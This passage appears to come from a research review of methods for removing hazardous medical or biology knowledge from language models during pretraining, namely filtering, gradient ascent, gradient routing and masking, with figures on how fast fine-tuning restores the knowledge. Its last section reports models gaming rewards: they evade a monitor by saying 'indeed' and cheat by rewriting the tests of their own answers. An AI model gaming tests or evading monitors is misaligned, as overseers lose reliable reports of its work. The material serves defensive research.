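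The experiments targeted medicine, with biology as the closest subject to keep, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens damaged biology less than filtering documents. With document filtering, the largest models used about 30 times the training compute that an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. With token filtering, this ratio, called the compute slowdown, was over 7,000. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

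Filtering has no built-in protection against labelling mistakes, because the model learns from any medical text the classifier misses. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier could still work if they set it to remove more text, but this also removed more harmless material and required more training compute.

### Gradient ascent during pretraining

Retraining can sometimes reverse the effect of data filtering at relatively low cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) showed this in models of protein sequences, so its researchers withheld their models, data and fine-tuning code.

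Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found the same with medical text, and then strengthened filtering with gradient ascent. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of all tokens, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one ascent step on the most medical part of the removed text. The table compares their largest models, with about a billion parameters. The first two columns of figures give the change in loss relative to an unfiltered model. The last column gives the amount of medical text needed to bring each model to the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers.

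| Design | General text | Biology exam answers | Medical tokens to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with ascent | +0.01 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

Ascent multiplied the retraining needed by about 20 in a model with a billion parameters and did little harm elsewhere, although the same objective wrecks models that have already been trained. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that this is because ordinary pretraining keeps supporting useful predictions while ascent opposes medical ones. On a smaller model, ascent gave a better trade-off between resistance to retraining and general loss than six alternatives, including a version of ascent that stops once a token is improbable enough. With 113 million parameters, ascent multiplied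 the retraining needed by only 3.

A high loss was no more reliable a sign of success here than after ordinary unlearning. Training software uses running averages of past gradients to set the size of each step. When ordinary training and gradient ascent shared these averages, the loss rose by 11.0 instead of 0.5 on medical papers in the smallest model, and by 25.6 instead of 0.6 on biology abstracts. Nearly all the extra medical loss disappeared within the first few steps of retraining.

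Even the most resistant model caught up after training on text equal to 0.01% of its pretraining data. On medical exam answers, its advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of a longer attack. Ascent during pretraining therefore makes recovery harder but does not prevent it.

### Weights set aside for deletion

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example, so text about the target mainly changes a reserved group of weights. The whole network still takes part in each prediction. After training, the developer deletes the reserved group and briefly trains the model on retain data to repair the damage.

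The main advantage is that the labels can be incomplete. Suppose labelled stories about forests have trained the reserved weights to predict forest words. When the network then trains on an unlabelled forest story, those weights already help predict it, so the error is small and the rest of the network learns little from it. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

The test of routing used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with stories that mention forests or trees as the target. When some of those stories had no label, routing removed more than filtering did, both immediately and after retraining on 64 forest stories. With complete labels, filtering resisted retraining best. An alternative design gave forest stories their own module and never ran it alongside the module for other stories. It failed unless every forest story had a label, which supports the idea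 that absorption depends on the reserved weights taking part in every prediction. Routing also made the model worse at the stories it was meant to keep, and this damage grew with the amount of text routed.

In a test on a larger model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed only 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the reserved weights at first raised the loss more on general text (by 1.94) than on hazardous biology (by 1.69). After a short repair and retraining on two biology documents, the increases were 0.03 on general text and 0.18 on hazardous biology. This gap was almost as large with the 20 words excluded from the calculation, so the effect had spread beyond them. However, retraining on two documents is a very light test of relearning.

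Selective gradient masking is a stricter version. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) divide the training text into three groups. Text labelled as the target changes only the reserved weights. Some of the text labelled as harmless trains the network with those weights switched off, so that the model learns to work without them. Everything else trains the whole network normally.

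One experiment measured how much mislabelled text leaks into the weights that are kept. It used a model with 64 million parameters, trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens, a fifth of the Spanish text, had no label. After the weights set aside for Spanish were deleted, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is equivalent to a leakage of about 0.7% of the unlabelled text. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition. Leakage with isolated weights fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny by current standards.

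The researchers then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed biology. They compared masking with a weak filter, which removed articles labelled as biology, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The compute penalty in the table is how much less training compute, as a share of its total, an unfiltered model would need to match the result.

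| | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Penalty, related sciences | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Penalty, general topics | −10% | −15% | 5% |
| Steps to relearn biology | 325 | 350 | 350 |

The penalties for general topics are negative after filtering because filtering freed compute for training on more general text. Masking removed the most biology knowledge and kept more knowledge of related sciences than the strict filter did. RMU's effect disappeared after 50 relearning steps, or 13 million biology tokens, compared with 92 million for masking. Some of masking's resistance may come from a slightly weaker model. Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with a weakly filtered one whose training they stopped early so that both performed equally well on general topics, and the two relearning curves converged late in relearning.

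Masking also produces two models from one training run, since the developer can keep a version with the reserved weights for trusted users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends this to several small modules, each for one capability, which the developer can switch on or off separately.

### Comparing the costs

| | Distillation | Filtering | Routing and masking |
|---|---|---|---|
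| When the developer must know the target | After training | Before training | Before training |
| Labels needed | About 0.01% of the text | All of the text | Part of the target text |
| Extra compute | 60–80% of full retraining | Under 1% for the classifier | About 5% on general topics |
| Measured side effects | MMLU 4.88% lower on Gemma-2-2B | None outside biology at 6.9 billion parameters | 38% penalty on related sciences |
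| Relearning test | 500 steps, close to a filtered model | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | 350 steps, 92 million tokens |

The last row can't be used to rank the three designs, because the studies define recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up after 0.1 million tokens, Shilov and colleagues' after 85 million, and O'Brien and colleagues' had not caught up after 305 million. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the fastest learning rate and measured loss on medical papers, which also falls as a model learns the papers' vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to exam questions, which require particular facts. Comparisons within a study are more reliable, and in those comparisons all three designs resisted recovery for much longer than unlearning applied to a finished model.

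The choice depends mainly on timing. If a developer discovers a hazard after training, filtering and routing both require retraining from scratch, so only distillation can start from the existing model. Distillation also adds little work if the developer already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one. Filtering is the simplest choice for a hazard known in advance, and for data deletion it produces the retrained reference model. Routing is most useful when the labels are unreliable, but the tests of whether it removes hazardous knowledge have used the smallest models.

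### Behaviours without a source text

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as facts about a virus, but not for propensities such as flattery or cheating. Those facts come from a limited number of documents, while a propensity could come from almost anywhere in the data. They cite two studies in which models trained without toxic or otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts, after safety training, than models trained on unfiltered data. A model may need some familiarity with harmful requests to recognise and refuse them. Rathi and Radford found no such problem when filtering out knowledge, since their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered model did.

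A developer can sometimes filter out examples of the behaviour itself, but the model can still learn from those the filter misses. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, show this with a small model that answered simple questions and earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed". A monitor caught every such word except "indeed", and penalising the flagged answers taught the model to say "indeed" every time. Across six tasks of this type, filtering out the flagged answers also led mostly to cheating that the monitor couldn't detect.

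Their alternative, GRAFT, applies gradient routing to reinforcement learning. It adds two groups of neurons to a trained model. Answers flagged by the monitor change only one group, which the developer deletes after training. The monitor never affects the reward, so training doesn't favour cheating that escapes it. GRAFT was tested on Qwen3-8B with arithmetic puzzles that let the model cheat by rewriting the test of its own answer. The monitor caught only the crudest rewrites. When flagged answers were penalised, the model stopped making those rewrites but cheated in another way on about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, cheating of all kinds fell almost to zero after the deletion. In a version where cheating was impossible, the model solved 16 percentage points more puzzles than it had before training.

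Absorption may not be the reason. In the puzzle experiment, the model already earned its reward with the crude rewrites, so it never explored the others, and the researchers call their evidence for absorption weak. GRAFT can also put useful skills in the neurons that are later deleted, and if every attempt during training is a cheat, the model has no honest answers to learn from. Without extra training in the form the developer would deploy, performance fell nearly to zero on two of the six small tasks.

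A further experiment trained Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. When a prompt told the model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 tasks after GRAFT, but on about 30% after training on perfectly filtered sessions. It had also cheated on about 30% before this training, so even a perfect filter only kept the new data from strengthening an existing tendency. The experiment ran each method only once, and a model that ignores an instruction to cheat may ignore other instructions too. Without that prompt, most methods produced similarly low rates of cheating, but filtering out only the labelled sessions did not.

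In other cases, the training data contains no examples of the behaviour to filter out. The insecure code that made models give harmful advice contained no advice, so a filter for harmful advice would have kept it. Subliminal learning is even harder to catch. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, teacher models trained on the questions of a difficult science exam wrote sequences of numbers. Every student model improved on the exam, including those trained only on the numbers.
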